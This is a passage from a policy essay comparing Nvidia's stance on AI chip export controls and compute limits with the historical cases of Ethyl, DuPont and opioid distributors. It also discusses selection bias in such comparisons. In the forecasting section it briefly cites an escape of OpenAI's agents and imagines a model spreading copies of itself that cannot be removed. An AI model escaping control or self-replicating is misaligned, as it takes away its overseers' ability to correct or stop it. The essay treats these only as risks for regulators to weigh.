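Nvidia is better placed than drug distributors to spot large orders, because it makes most of the chips that smugglers want, whereas a pharmacy could split an order among several distributors so that none of them saw the total. But Nvidia's final users are harder to trace, because chips may pass through several companies before reaching them, while a pharmacy usually hands its pills directly to patients.

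Chip suppliers also face a weaker threat of lawsuits than opioid suppliers did. American counties could show how many pills had arrived and how many residents had died, but harm is much harder to trace to a particular shipment of chips.

#### Rules that bind only American firms

DuPont's experience supports Nvidia's argument that restricting only American companies helps their foreign competitors. After the US banned CFCs in aerosols, European companies kept making them for that use and gained market share. European satellite makers also gained market share when the US later restricted satellite exports. A treaty solved the CFC problem because it restricted every major producer.

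A treaty with China could not replace export controls, because the controls are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. But an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment could hold American toolmakers' foreign competitors to the same limits, as the Montreal Protocol did for DuPont's. The protocol is a closer parallel for slowing AI development, since a limit on both American and Chinese developers would address the objection that China would overtake the United States.

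### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Chips have no safer substitute

DuPont could support a phase-out of CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. Nvidia has no comparable substitute. Any of its chips that can read medical scans can also help train a dangerous model, because both tasks depend on the same kinds of calculation. A chip with location verification is the closest thing to a safer product. It would help curb smuggling, but it wouldn't stop a legal buyer from building something dangerous.

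So Nvidia is less likely to find a strict limit profitable one day. It might support location checks if they helped it win export licences faster, or if its rivals found them harder to provide. But it would have no similar reason to accept a cap on computing power.

#### Chips have many uses

Lead served one purpose in petrol, and refiners could make good petrol without it. When the EPA set out to cut lead emissions by 60–65%, people could still drive as much as before. If a government cut AI computing by the same percentage, hospitals, banks and universities would lose computing power, as would developers of dangerous models, unless officials could tell their uses apart.

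Opioids are more like chips in this respect, because the same pill can treat a cancer patient or supply someone who is addicted. Lawmakers kept opioids legal and tried to control who received them. Export controls and customer checks work the same way, which is one reason opioid distributors are a better model for chip rules than Ethyl is. But a chip supplier may never find out what its customer's customer is training, whereas a doctor can examine a patient before prescribing.

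#### The gravest harms are forecasts

People were already dying from opioid overdoses when distributors asked Congress for a new standard. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale some developers fear, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Jensen Huang can reasonably ask for better evidence than companies faced in the opioid dispute.

The lead and ozone cases resemble AI more than they now seem to, because regulators acted in both before the science was settled. The EPA would probably have lost the *Ethyl* case if the judges had required proof of actual harm instead of a significant risk. Lawmakers could likewise require action on AI when there is a significant risk, but they would still have to decide which risks are significant.

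Scientists could check their forecasts by measuring lead in blood and ozone in the atmosphere. Forecasts of ozone loss fell at first and then proved too low, so uncertainty was not a good reason to relax. AI researchers can count incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, but no measurement shows how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. A government that waits for a warning as clear as the ozone hole may get one in time, or may never get one.

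Waiting also prolonged the damage to the ozone layer, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The case for acting early on AI is weaker than it was for CFCs if AI's harms can be reversed quickly, but stronger if a model could spread copies of itself that nobody can remove.

### Why three cases can't show how often suppliers resist

This comparison includes Ethyl, DuPont and the distributors because they resisted safety rules. Three such cases would be easy to find even if only 50 of 1,000 suppliers had resisted, and just as easy if 900 had. These cases can therefore help to explain how resistance works and what ends it, but they can't show that a chip supplier is likely to behave the same way.

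The best-known cases of suppliers fighting safety rules are famous partly because the products turned out to be dangerous, but a supplier's opposition doesn't always mean its product is dangerous. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, and the industry fought the ban. Scientists later found that saccharin causes cancer in rats through a process that doesn't apply to people, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected causes of cancer.

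Suppliers sometimes support rules as well. In 1976 DuPont's chairman had a senior executive help officials and Congress draft a law that required chemical companies to test new products at their own expense. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support a law making companies pay to clean up old waste sites. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, it later supported a phase-out of HFCs, which are CFC substitutes that contribute to global warming.

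A fairer study would choose proposed safety rules before looking at how suppliers responded, much as Frank Baumgartner's team chose lobbying issues before finding out who had won. Researchers could record what share of each supplier's income was at stake and whether it had a substitute to sell. If suppliers with a substitute dropped their opposition sooner than equally exposed suppliers without one, Nvidia's position would probably last longer than DuPont's did.
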